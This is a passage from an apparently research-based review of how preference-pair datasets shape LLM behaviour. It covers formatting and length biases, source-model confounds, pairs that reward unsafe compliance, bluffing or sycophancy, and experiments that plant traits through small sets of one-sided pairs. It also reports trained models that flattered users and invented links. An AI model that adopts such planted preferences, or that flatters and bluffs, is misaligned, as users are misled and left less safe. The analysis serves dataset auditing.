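They also made pairs of responses that were identical except for one kind of formatting. When the difference was bold text, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the bold version with a win rate of 89.5%. FsfairX, the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used to check labels, favoured it in 95.5% of pairs. FsfairX's agreement with a dataset's labels may therefore partly reflect a bias toward bold text in both.

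To find out how much data it takes to create a preference for formatting, Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the formatting and the rejected one was the same text without it. Without the added pairs, the trained reward model gave bold text a win rate of 57.5% and lists 51.0%. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the rates rose to 88.0% for bold text and 77.5% for lists. Even 0.14% raised the rate for lists to 71.5%.

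These conditions make it easy to plant a preference, because no other pair in the data differed on the formatting. Suppose a dataset already had 2,000 pairs that differ on bold text, split evenly. Adding 500 pairs in which bold text always wins would raise its win rate among all pairs that differ on it to only 60%. A few one-sided pairs matter most when a property is otherwise absent, and an auditor can easily overlook that property because its mean difference is close to zero.

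The researchers next used the biased reward models to select responses and train models. Best-of-n sampling draws several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 256 increased the share of selected responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without any planted pairs.

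Training had a larger effect. In ordinary DPO, the researchers labelled one batch of the model's responses and trained on it. In iterative DPO, they split the same number of prompts into three rounds, and the updated model wrote new responses for each round. The table gives the results with the reward model biased towards both formats:

| Training | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length |
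|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one batch | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Each round gives the model another chance to try the formatting and be rewarded for it. A team watching only the benchmark would have taken the tripled win rate as a success and missed that bold text had spread to a quarter of the responses.

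The planted pairs may not be the only cause of the bold text. Zhang and colleagues also measured a model that Dong and colleagues had trained from the same starting point by iterative DPO. The reward model used in that training had more preference data and no planted pairs, but the resulting model still used bold text in 41.5% of its responses.

### When one model writes every chosen response

If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, there is a source-model confound: every habit that distinguishes the two models correlates with the label. This recipe is popular because it needs no judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between a larger model's responses and a smaller one's, even if neither is very good. The Olmo 3 developers found that such pairs and GPT-judged pairs gave complementary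 gains, and *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports improvements on reasoning tasks.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examined the confound directly. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that have some feature, such as a bulleted list, and $p_r$ the share for the rejected model. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when both responses have it or both lack it, can identify the chosen response with accuracy

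$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses lists in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 40%, the accuracy is 75%. The gap $p_c - p_r$ is the mean difference an auditor would compute from an outcome table. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't shrink it. The overall gap can also be zero when there are opposite gaps in, for example, code and mathematics.

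To test the recipe, the researchers kept the prompts of an existing dataset, whose responses came from many models and whose labels came from an LLM judge. They replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, always choosing the larger model's. The lengths changed dramatically for some pairs:

| Chosen model / rejected model | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
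|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, many models | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B / OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B / OLMo 2 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

The OLMo 2 pairs would pass a length check, but style still distinguishes the models. Curci and colleagues gave a classifier 11 formatting features, such as boxed answers, bold text and the number of LaTeX symbols, but not length. On school mathematics problems, it separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUC of 0.83 for one OLMo 2 pair. The AUC was 1.00, a perfect separation, for another pair of models, which the researchers picked to show how extreme the problem can get.

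The training curves are consistent with this explanation. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model being trained gives the chosen response the higher implicit reward. It was about 27% higher with single-pair data than with the original dataset, although the benchmark results were worse. Curci and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had learned the shortcuts. The curves alone don't establish this, because replacing the responses also changed the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. A larger gap, or more consistent labels, would also make the pairs easier to learn.

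The researchers also drew responses from several models without adding a judge, first from the generators they had already used and then from a new group of nine. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model in training | Original dataset with judge | Average of the single pairs | Same generators, mixed | Nine generators, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
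| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

Single pairs did worse than the original dataset for every model. OLMo 2 1B, the model the prompts were designed for, gained 4.80 points on four benchmarks from the original dataset but lost 0.14 on average from the single pairs.

The confound's share of this gap is harder to determine because the original dataset also had a judge and different responses. The column that mixes the same generators is the fairest test of diversity. Its benefit over single pairs is at most 0.4 points, and one model gets no benefit. The nine-generator mixture helps more in three cases, but it adds new models as well as more variety. Length doesn't neatly explain the pattern either. Across the four models in the table, the OLMo 2 32B/1B pair was the best single pair, with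 an average gain of 0.95 points, but both OLMo 2 pairs made OLMo 2 1B worse.

Curci and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the style features caused the benchmark results. They could have tested this by changing the features directly during training, but they considered that impractical in a large dataset where the relevant features vary by subject and nobody can list them in advance.

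Counting formatting features may miss some differences between two models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can spread through preference pairs on neutral subjects. Its experiments included pairs with the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B.

### A dataset with little length bias

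Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found no strong surface pattern in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the average difference within a pair was about three words. Sentiment and politeness had almost no correlation with the labels, and refusals were about equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Adding length to a text-based reward model raised its AUC only from 0.74 to 0.77.

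These figures probably understate the differences. Other teams counted roughly 75 to 80 tokens per response in HH-RLHF, far less than 940 characters, so Oprea and Bâra seem to have included the conversation that both responses share. Shared text doesn't change the 16-character gap, but it makes the gap a smaller share of the total length. It could also hide differences in refusals, because a refusal earlier in the conversation would count for both sides, and their refusal rate of 72–73% is suspiciously high.

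The small overall gap may also reflect opposite patterns that cancel out between HH-RLHF's separate helpfulness and harmlessness collections. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO didn't make answers longer. Short responses such as refusals are often the harmless ones. To check for cancellation, an auditor would need to repeat Oprea and Bâra's count within each collection.

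### When is length a fair sign of quality?

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates judged quality into desirability (qualities such as relevance and logic) and information mass (the amount of information in the response). Extra length can add information, but it doesn't always.

In the arena data that Zhang and colleagues counted, the responses human voters preferred were 32 words longer on average. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model lengthen answers while changing nothing else, people preferred the longer version only a third of the time. So the arena's length gap probably reflects content in part, and removing it completely would discard some of what people wanted. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing reward models' reliance on length also lowered their accuracy. On prompts where annotators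 favoured longer responses, the failure rate more than doubled.

Some newer reward models have overcorrected and penalize long answers, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). To test for length bias, the researchers generate a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect one for each school mathematics question, then check whether length alone ever makes a reward model prefer the incorrect answer. An auditor can apply the same idea to preference pairs by counting how often the longer response wins when both are correct, and how often a longer wrong answer beats a shorter correct one. The second count should be close to zero, whatever length the team prefers.

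Whether a preference for length matters depends on the objective. The Olmo 3 developers wanted concise answers, so they controlled length during DPO. This lowered benchmark scores at that stage, but the length-controlled model performed better after reinforcement learning. In medicine, a preference for length can hide a more serious safety problem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred responses to clinical cases were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with the ratings most relevant to safety.

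## When have pairs rewarded the wrong side of a safety or honesty question?

Accidentally rewarding bold text makes a model irritating, but rewarding answers to dangerous requests, or answers that sound certain when the facts are unclear, can make it harmful. The best-measured example comes from LMArena, the public voting site.

### Votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF, their sparse-autoencoder method, to LMArena's votes and found that refusing the user's request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points when length is held equal. No other feature has a larger effect. If the effect is symmetric around 50%, a refusing response wins about 35% of its comparisons.

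Many refusals are unnecessary, so a low win rate for refusals isn't necessarily a fault. To check, Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the feature was strongest. One response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often supplied unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions also lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. The drop was the same after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so voters weren't just reacting to being turned down.

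Explicit refusals appeared in 8.8% of the data, but the refusal feature was present in 16%, so the feature probably also covers softer ways of declining. The 31-point average may partly reflect evasive answers to harmless questions.

These votes accurately record what LMArena's voters preferred. Nobody asks the voters to judge safety, and someone who requests an explicit story prefers the response that provides it to the one that doesn't. But when a developer wants a model to refuse such requests, training on these votes rewards the wrong response.

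Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It got 8.9% right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. The researchers then flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on other subjects stayed within the margin of error. A small, identifiable set of pairs had therefore caused much of the damage, though the new model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

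LMArena also uses its votes to rank chatbots by Elo score, which is a Bradley–Terry score on a different scale. A lead of 50 Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of 57%. With the flipped labels, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The original ranking is still a fair measure of what voters liked, but it is a poor guide for choosing a model that should refuse dangerous requests.

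### When annotators were asked about harm

Anthropic built part of HH-RLHF to teach harmlessness. Workers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, then picked the more harmful of two responses, and the other was recorded as the chosen response. As a result, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowers a response's win rate in HH-RLHF by 14 points.

A response can be less harmful than its alternative and still be harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, labelled about 4,200 of the chosen responses in the harmlessness data by hand:

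| What the chosen response does | Share |
|---|---|
| Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Fails to perform, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question | 44.5% |
| Gives harmful content | 43.7% |

The annotators may have followed their instructions in all of these pairs. Where both responses were harmful, they could only pick the milder one, which Chehbouni and colleagues call an "illusion of choice". The workers' prompts ranged from questions about violent crimes to one asking what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

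The harm these responses do depends on how a developer uses them. DPO only raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so a mildly harmful response that beats a very harmful one can still make a model less harmful. But developers often train a model to imitate the chosen responses before applying DPO, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their experiments. In that first stage, the model learns to write the harmful responses too.

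The table covers only the chosen responses, so it can't show what the pairs reward. If nonsense was equally common among the rejected responses, the data gives it no overall advantage. An auditor would also need to label the rejected responses and fill in a complete outcome table.

### Confidence and agreement

HH-RLHF also contains a helpfulness portion, about 73% of the data, for which annotators considered quality, completeness and factual accuracy. Across the dataset, Movva and colleagues found a 14-point penalty for responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly. The two responses differed on this feature in 23% of pairs.

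Penalizing uncertainty makes sense when the model knows the answer, because a hedge then only wastes the reader's time. When the model doesn't know, the confident response is probably wrong, but the annotator may not notice. Suppose that a share $e$ of confident answers are wrong, that annotators notice a share $c$ of these errors, and that they prefer the confident answer unless they notice one. A response that admits uncertainty then wins

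$$e \times c$$

of its comparisons with confident answers. On hard questions where 80% of confident answers are wrong and annotators notice 30% of the errors, uncertainty wins only 24% of the time, although it was the better response in 80% of pairs. Annotators would have to catch more than 62.5% of the errors before uncertainty won a majority. A sincere preference for helpful answers can therefore produce pairs that reward bluffing.

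A model trained on such pairs might learn to answer whenever it can, or never to sound unsure. Movva and colleagues warn of the second outcome and cite Zhou and colleagues, who found that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence. The 14-point figure doesn't separate honest uncertainty from evasion. It may also hide a difference between the two portions of the dataset, because deflecting a dangerous request is often right. An auditor would want to count honest uncertainty and evasion separately, and to split each count by whether the model could have answered correctly.

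Among Reddit users, definitive, unqualified answers had a win rate 8 points higher. In PRISM, which has conversations on controversial topics, asserting a definitive opinion lowered the win rate by 8 points, and refusing to share any opinion lowered it by 14. PRISM's annotators seem to have wanted engagement without dogmatism, which a single feature for "uncertainty" would miss.

Sycophancy creates a similar problem because people often vote on responses to their own views. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that annotators in human preference data were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. This was early evidence that sycophancy could come from the comparisons and not only from how a model generalizes.

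In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. In May, the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the update combined several changes, the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Users also rate one response at a time, so the ratings aren't preference pairs, although a developer could easily turn them into pairs with the same bias.

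### Does UltraFeedback trade safety for helpfulness?

UltraFeedback reduces GPT-4's four ratings to one label for each pair. *Helpful or Safe?* tests whether that label favours helpfulness over safety. The researchers scored both responses in 500 random pairs with three reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the labels in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, which is normal for this dataset. The third, the safety-scoring component of ArmoRM, agreed in only 45.2%. The researchers interpret this gap as a sign that the labels encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

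The 45.2% is slightly below chance (p = 0.033), with a 95% interval from about 41% to just under 50%. The result is good evidence that the labels don't track safety as this scorer measures it, but much weaker evidence that they favor the responses it rates less safe.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the prompts. For a request to summarize an article, both responses are normally safe, and a safety scorer will rank them by small, perhaps meaningless differences. Suppose that a share $s$ of the pairs raises a real safety question, that the scorer agrees with the labels in a share $a$ of those, and that its agreement on the remaining pairs is 50%. Its overall agreement is then

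$$A = \frac{1}{2} - s\left(\frac{1}{2} - a\right)$$

For this to equal 45.2%, at least 9.6% of the pairs must raise a safety question, even if the labels favour the less safe response in all of them. If the labels favour it in three quarters of them, 19% of the pairs must raise one.

UltraFeedback probably doesn't contain that many. According to the counts in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), its prompts come from six sources:

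| Source of prompts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 20,939 |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 |
| FalseQA | 2,339 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 |

None of these is a safety collection, and Djuhera and colleagues classify 49% of UltraFeedback's prompts as requests for information. Some information requests are dangerous, and ShareGPT consists of real users' conversations, so the share of safety-relevant prompts isn't zero. But if it is well below 10%, something else must explain part of the result. Length may be one cause, because UltraFeedback's chosen responses are longer on average, and a longer answer has more room for content that lowers its safety score. Labelling the 500 prompts and repeating the comparison on the safety-relevant ones would settle much of this, although 25 or 50 pairs would give only a rough estimate.

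Training results don't point to a strong preference against safety either. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Tulu 2's safety score was 91.8 before training on a version of UltraFeedback labeled from its fine-grained ratings, and 91.9 afterwards. Training on only the ShareGPT prompts lowered the score to 87.5, so an auditor looking for unsafe pairs should probably start with those prompts.

Pairs that ignore safety don't necessarily undo earlier safety training. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety and then used DPO to make them more helpful. The agents kept 94% of their safety gains, or 90% when the training was stronger. But the outcome depends on the data and the model. *where do llm values come from* reports that Olmo 3 became less safe during its DPO stage.

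### Clinicians who rated safety and preference separately

Most datasets record only which response won, so an auditor has to infer whether it was safer. *Preferred, Not Safer* uses data that records both preferences and safety ratings. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries used a platform called MOOVE to make 26,804 comparisons between answers to medical questions, without knowing which of 13 models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or lower means the answer has a clinically meaningful fault.

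The researchers conclude, partly from comparing whole models, that preference is a poor proxy for safety. GPT-OSS 120B, the model clinicians preferred most, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while second-place Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7.2%. Across models, the paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures and describes the two as misaligned.

That correlation is doubtful. The correlation between preference score and harmlessness failure rate, calculated from the 12 models in the paper's own results table, is about −0.06, or practically zero. The models also answered different questions, and those that can read images received more of the difficult cases, including electrocardiograms, on which 89.9% of answers had a serious fault. Comparing the models therefore can't separate clinicians' preferences from the difficulty of the cases.

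The comparisons within pairs are more informative because both answers address the same case. The researchers analysed 5,168 pairs for which they had complete data. The table splits them by how the same clinician rated the two answers:

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Equal | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

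*Preferred, Not Safer* emphasizes that 46.0% of votes carry no positive signal about harmlessness, because the chosen answer was rated no higher than the rejected one. In nearly all of those votes, the two harmlessness ratings were tied. When the harmlessness ratings differed, the less harmful answer won 93% of the time, and when the accuracy ratings differed, the more accurate answer won 97% of the time. An outcome table would therefore show that these pairs reward safety and accuracy very consistently. However, clinicians may have adjusted their ratings to fit their preferences, or the reverse, which would overstate the agreement.

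The researchers also estimated how well different features predict the votes, using a measure of fit called pseudo-$R^2$:

| Features | Pseudo-$R^2$ | Share of the three groups' total |
|---|---|---|
| Surface: length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 51.6% |
| Safety: accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 48.3% |
| Behaviour: refusing, or telling the patient to seek care | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| All features together | 0.731 | – |

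Judging by the shares, surface features seem to slightly outweigh safety features, but much of what predicts the votes is common to both groups. Their separate values add up to 1.139, compared with 0.731 for the two groups together. Adding surface features to safety features improves the fit by 0.18, and doing the reverse improves it by 0.14. "Surface" is also a questionable label for completeness in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous.

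A preference dataset built from these votes would still not show whether the chosen answer was acceptable. In 42% of pairs, the clinician gave both answers the same harmlessness rating, so the label depends on other qualities. Both answers in a tied pair can be harmful, so a team should keep the ratings alongside the votes and check how the chosen answer was rated.

### Recording why a refusal won

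Whether a refusal should win depends on the request, so a label can be wrong because the labeller misread the prompt. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, describe a labelling method that makes such errors visible. A language model answers fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as whether the topic is sensitive, whether the user wants a method or a list of steps, and whether the response refuses. Eight written rules then turn the answers into one of five verdicts, from most to least preferred:

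1. Helpful compliance is a useful answer to a harmless request. It also covers sensitive topics if the user presents the request as study, history or fiction and doesn't ask for a method or steps.
2. Justified refusal mainly means declining to give a method or steps on a sensitive topic.
3. Partial compliance neither refuses nor provides useful information.
4. Unjustified refusal means declining a request that the rules allow.
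5. Harmful compliance is a useful answer to a request for a method or steps on a sensitive topic.

The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. Because the method stores every answer and rule, an auditor can trace a label to the step that produced it. Lyu and Rahmani obtained 465 pairs in this way, with the following outcomes:

| Chosen response | Rejected: unjustified refusal | Rejected: harmful compliance |
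|---|---|---|
| Helpful compliance | 373 | 0 |
| Justified refusal | 0 | 90 |
| Partial compliance | 2 | 0 |

Refusals win only 19% of these pairs overall, but they win all 90 in which the rules call for a refusal and lose the other 375. The rules are debatable. They treat pharmacology as a sensitive topic, so clear instructions for disposing of old medicines could count as harmful compliance.

In an earlier version of the labels, the language model reread the prompt with each response, and its interpretation often depended on the response. In 291 of the 481 pairs that Lyu and Rahmani started with, it gave different answers to at least one question about the same prompt. It could label a request harmless when shown with a helpful answer and dangerous when shown with a refusal. Both responses then received a good verdict, and the helpful one won.

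Lyu and Rahmani then had the model read each prompt once, without a response, and used that reading for both responses. Of the 481 labels, 400 stayed the same and 65 reversed. Another 11 pairs became ties and five no longer fitted any rule, leaving 465 labelled pairs. The published counts imply that at least 62 of the 65 reversals changed the chosen response from an answer to a refusal.

To test whether this matters for a trained model, the researchers used DPO on Gemma 4 12B with both versions of the labels, running each version with five random seeds. They tested the models on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and on 655 toxic prompts. With the shared reading, the model refused 40.8% of the harmless prompts, 3.0 percentage points less than with the earlier labels (95% interval 1.8 to 4.2). On toxic prompts, the difference was 0.2 points, with an interval that includes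 zero. The results were similar overall when the intervals also accounted for the choice of test prompts.

The direction is surprising, because the new labels contain more pairs in which a refusal wins. A second experiment, on 443 of the pairs, shows the same pattern. It adds labels from an LLM judge, which was the same language model giving verdicts directly:

| Labels | Pairs with a refusal chosen | Refusals of harmless prompts | Refusals of toxic prompts |
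|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| LLM judge | 11 | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| Prompt read with each response | 23 to 29 | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| Prompt read once | 84 | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The order for the harmless prompts is the opposite of what you would predict from how often refusals win. The consistent labels may have helped the model distinguish between kinds of request, but the study did not test this. Reading the prompt once also required a new instruction to the language model, so the effect may not come from the sharing alone.

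The refusal rates come from a program that searched the first 400 characters of each response for phrases such as "I cannot", and nobody checked whether the responses without such phrases were safe or useful. Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the results vary between runs on the same pairs, but not how much they would vary with another model or dataset.

The stored reasons for a label can be wrong. On 200 prompts that six people had also labelled, the language model marked 43 as requesting explicit steps when the people's most common answer was no. It also failed to classify eight of the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, because it refused and offered support instead of filling in the form. If a labeller declines the most serious prompts, they can drop out of a dataset without anyone deciding to remove them. When Lyu and Rahmani had two other language models read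 the prompts, one reversed 46 of the 465 labels and the other 40.

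## Does the trained model learn what the audit says the pairs reward?

A prediction from an outcome table would have been wrong for Lyu and Rahmani's refusal experiment. Refusals won more often in their corrected pairs, yet the model trained on those pairs refused fewer harmless requests. Testing how reliable such predictions are requires writing down what the pairs reward, training a model on them, and comparing its behaviour before and after training.

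### Predictions from the Dolci pairs

Bhalla and colleagues did this with 259,842 pairs from Dolci, the open dataset on which they ran their two searches for rewarded features. From the pairs alone, they predicted how much each cluster of features would rise or fall during DPO. They then took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that already followed instructions and trained it on Dolci with DPO. They measured the same clusters in the model's answers to prompts before and after this training.

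The predictions from the search that starts from responses accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes ($R^2$ = 0.9). For the search that starts from prompts, whose clusters are often very small, the figure was 58% ($R^2$ = 0.58).

An $R^2$ of 0.9 is strong evidence that DPO moves a model in the direction of the pairs, but the conditions were favourable. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the result doesn't show what the model does with unfamiliar prompts. The predictions and the measurements also used the same kind of feature. If the sparse autoencoder had no feature for some property, it would be missing from both, and the fit would look just as good.

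Dolci contains groups of pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request, so the researchers expected DPO to weaken refusals. They put this prediction to a harder test by using outside benchmarks, including HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After DPO, the model refused fewer harmful requests. In one example, the model refused and suggested an alternative before DPO, but mostly complied and added disclaimers afterward. Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B also refused harmful requests less often after DPO on Dolci. So did a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but its pairs came from a different mixture, so its result isn't evidence about Dolci.

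The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which most designers would welcome. The suspicious pairs may have taught them to refuse less in general, even though those pairs concerned only unsafe requests. Or other pairs in Dolci may penalize unnecessary refusals, and the models may have learned the two behaviors separately. Counting the refusals in the pairs by type of prompt would show whether the dataset contains both signals.

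The prompt-based search led to four narrower predictions:

| Predicted behaviour | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Flattering the user on speculative physics questions | GPT-5.5 rated the praise on a seven-point scale |
| Writing fan fiction with questionable content | GPT-5.5 rated the content on a seven-point scale |
| Recognizing benchmark questions | The model had to name the benchmark a question came from |
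| Adding links to answers on sensitive subjects | A count of links, nearly all of them invented |

All four behaviours increased after DPO. For physics and fan fiction, the researchers wrote new prompts modelled on the relevant part of Dolci, so these two results don't depend on the model having seen the exact prompts.

On general sycophancy benchmarks, the model already scored high before DPO, and DPO changed its scores only slightly. This also fits the audit's prediction, because Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic pairs in Dolci outside the physics cluster. A developer who ran only the general benchmarks would have missed the problem in physics.

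The researchers present these four successes among their "most interesting and egregious results", so the four aren't a random sample of the search's predictions and can't be used to estimate its success rate.

### The same pairs, a different starting model

The effect of DPO also depends on what the starting model already does. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in Dolci by writing 13,680 pairs for each trait, in which the chosen response had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. An audit would find a very consistent preference in those pairs. But at normal training settings, the pairs weren't enough to teach the model a trait it hardly ever showed, such as constantly mentioning goblins.

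So the researchers also rewrote about 87,000 responses from the previous training stage's data, which the model learns to imitate. They report that altering both stages put goblins in half of the model's answers to a set of benchmark questions. Stronger DPO settings were an alternative, but they damaged the model's general abilities. An auditor who finds a strong preference for some rare behaviour should therefore check whether the starting model ever produces it.

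### Pairs that choose the wrong answer

In mathematics data, correctness is the obvious outcome to check. *Decomposing the Delta* tests how much it matters by building four datasets from the same 3,500 problems. One model, Nemotron-4B, wrote all the responses, and a larger one, Nemotron-8B, trained on each dataset with DPO. The last column gives the trained models' scores on science and engineering questions, which were unlike the training problems:

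| Chosen response | Rejected response | What a correctness table would show | Science and engineering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | Correct answers always win | 57.26% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | No information | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | No information | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | Wrong answers always win | 56.63% |

The starting model scored about 71.1% on mathematics, and all four trained models scored higher, from 71.9% to 73.0%. The model trained to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones scored highest, so the labels had some effect. But the lowest-scoring of the four was trained on pairs of two incorrect answers, not on the reversed pairs, where the incorrect answer was preferred over the correct one. An auditor would have rejected the reversed dataset immediately, yet training on it still raised the model's score.

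These differences are small, and the starting model was already good at mathematics. *Decomposing the Delta* suggests that this left little room for improvement in its other mathematics experiments, and the same limit could explain why four quite different datasets produced similar scores here. The order of the four scores is therefore less informative than the fact that none of them declined.

One possible explanation is that correctness depends only on the final answer. A response can contain careful reasoning but end with a mistake, or reach the right answer through muddled reasoning. If the chosen responses contain better reasoning on average, the pairs reward good reasoning whether or not the final answers are correct. Some of the gain may also come from DPO on the model's usual kind of problem, regardless of which response is labelled as chosen. Training on the same pairs with random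 labels would help to separate these explanations.

Errors may also be hard to learn as a category. Abstentions and refusals use similar words across prompts, so a network can easily represent what they have in common. Wrong answers to different problems may share little except being wrong. In the linear model of rewards, correctness is a feature like any other, but a real network can use it only if its internal vectors vary with it. An outcome table therefore probably predicts the trained model's behaviour better for refusals, abstentions and formatting than for correctness.

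### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

The four datasets were part of a wider test of delta learning, the idea that a model can learn from the gap in quality between two weak responses. *Decomposing the Delta* compares two ways of making pairs:

- In the verified pairs, a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote both responses, and a check of the final answer decided which was chosen.
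- In the unverified pairs, the chosen response came from a weaker model, s1-7B, and the rejected one from an even weaker one, s1-3B. Nobody checked the answers.

DPO on either kind of pair improved Nemotron-8B by a similar amount. Training the model to imitate only the chosen responses helped when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but made the model worse when they came from s1-7B. An audit that rates only the chosen responses would therefore have rejected the s1-7B pairs, even though DPO on them improved the model.

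The researchers then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores barely changed, but scores on science and code rose. To see what else had changed in the pairs, they asked a language model to rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- whether it uses the facts given in the problem
- whether its overall plan makes sense
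- whether each step follows from the last
- whether the calculations are right
- how much of the text is relevant

With s1-7B as the chosen model, the average gap in how well the steps followed was 0.96 points. With the largest model, Nemotron-49B, it was 2.08, and the gaps in the other four qualities widened too.

*Decomposing the Delta* concludes that these wider gaps explain the gains on science and code. That is plausible, but the gains could also come from differences between the source models. A further experiment avoids part of this problem by using s1-32B for every chosen response and s1-3B for every rejected one. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality gaps worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. Selecting pairs by the gap in how well the steps followed from one another helped most consistently. Even so, pairs with large gaps may differ from the rest in ways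 that nobody rated.

An audit that checks only correctness can therefore describe the labels accurately but predict the effects of training poorly. For reasoning data, the auditor should also compare the quality of the steps, especially in pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. A higher benchmark score after training on reversed pairs doesn't make the labels right, and a team that wants its data to reward correct answers still has a reason to fix them.

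### A good scoring rule can build poor pairs

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) tested whether a scoring rule that is good at picking the best response is also good for building preference pairs. In the task, a language model proposes engine designs. A design succeeds if it is feasible (it can be printed and fits in the available space) and meets a mass target.

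A separate network gave every design a feasibility score $s_F$ and a mass score $s_M$. Most of the rules then ranked designs by a weighted sum,

$$r = w\,s_F + s_M$$

The rules differed in how much weight they gave to feasibility. For each of 1,000 requirements, the researchers scored the same 16 designs under each rule and paired the four highest-scoring with the four lowest-scoring, which gave 4,000 pairs per rule. They trained the same small model three times on each set of pairs.

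In the table, the feasibility gap is the feasibility rate of chosen designs minus that of rejected designs, in percentage points. The mass gap is the difference in average error between rejected and chosen designs, on a logarithmic scale. "Solved" is the share of test requirements for which a common selection method found a successful design among 16 attempts.

| Ranking rule | Feasibility gap | Mass gap | Feasible designs after training | Solved |
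|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible designs first, then by mass | 48 | 0.63 | 80.4% | 75.8% |
| Weighted sum, $w = 1$ | 64 | 0.11 | 86.7% | 59.6% |
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.1$ | 48 | 0.52 | 86.7% | 77.0% |
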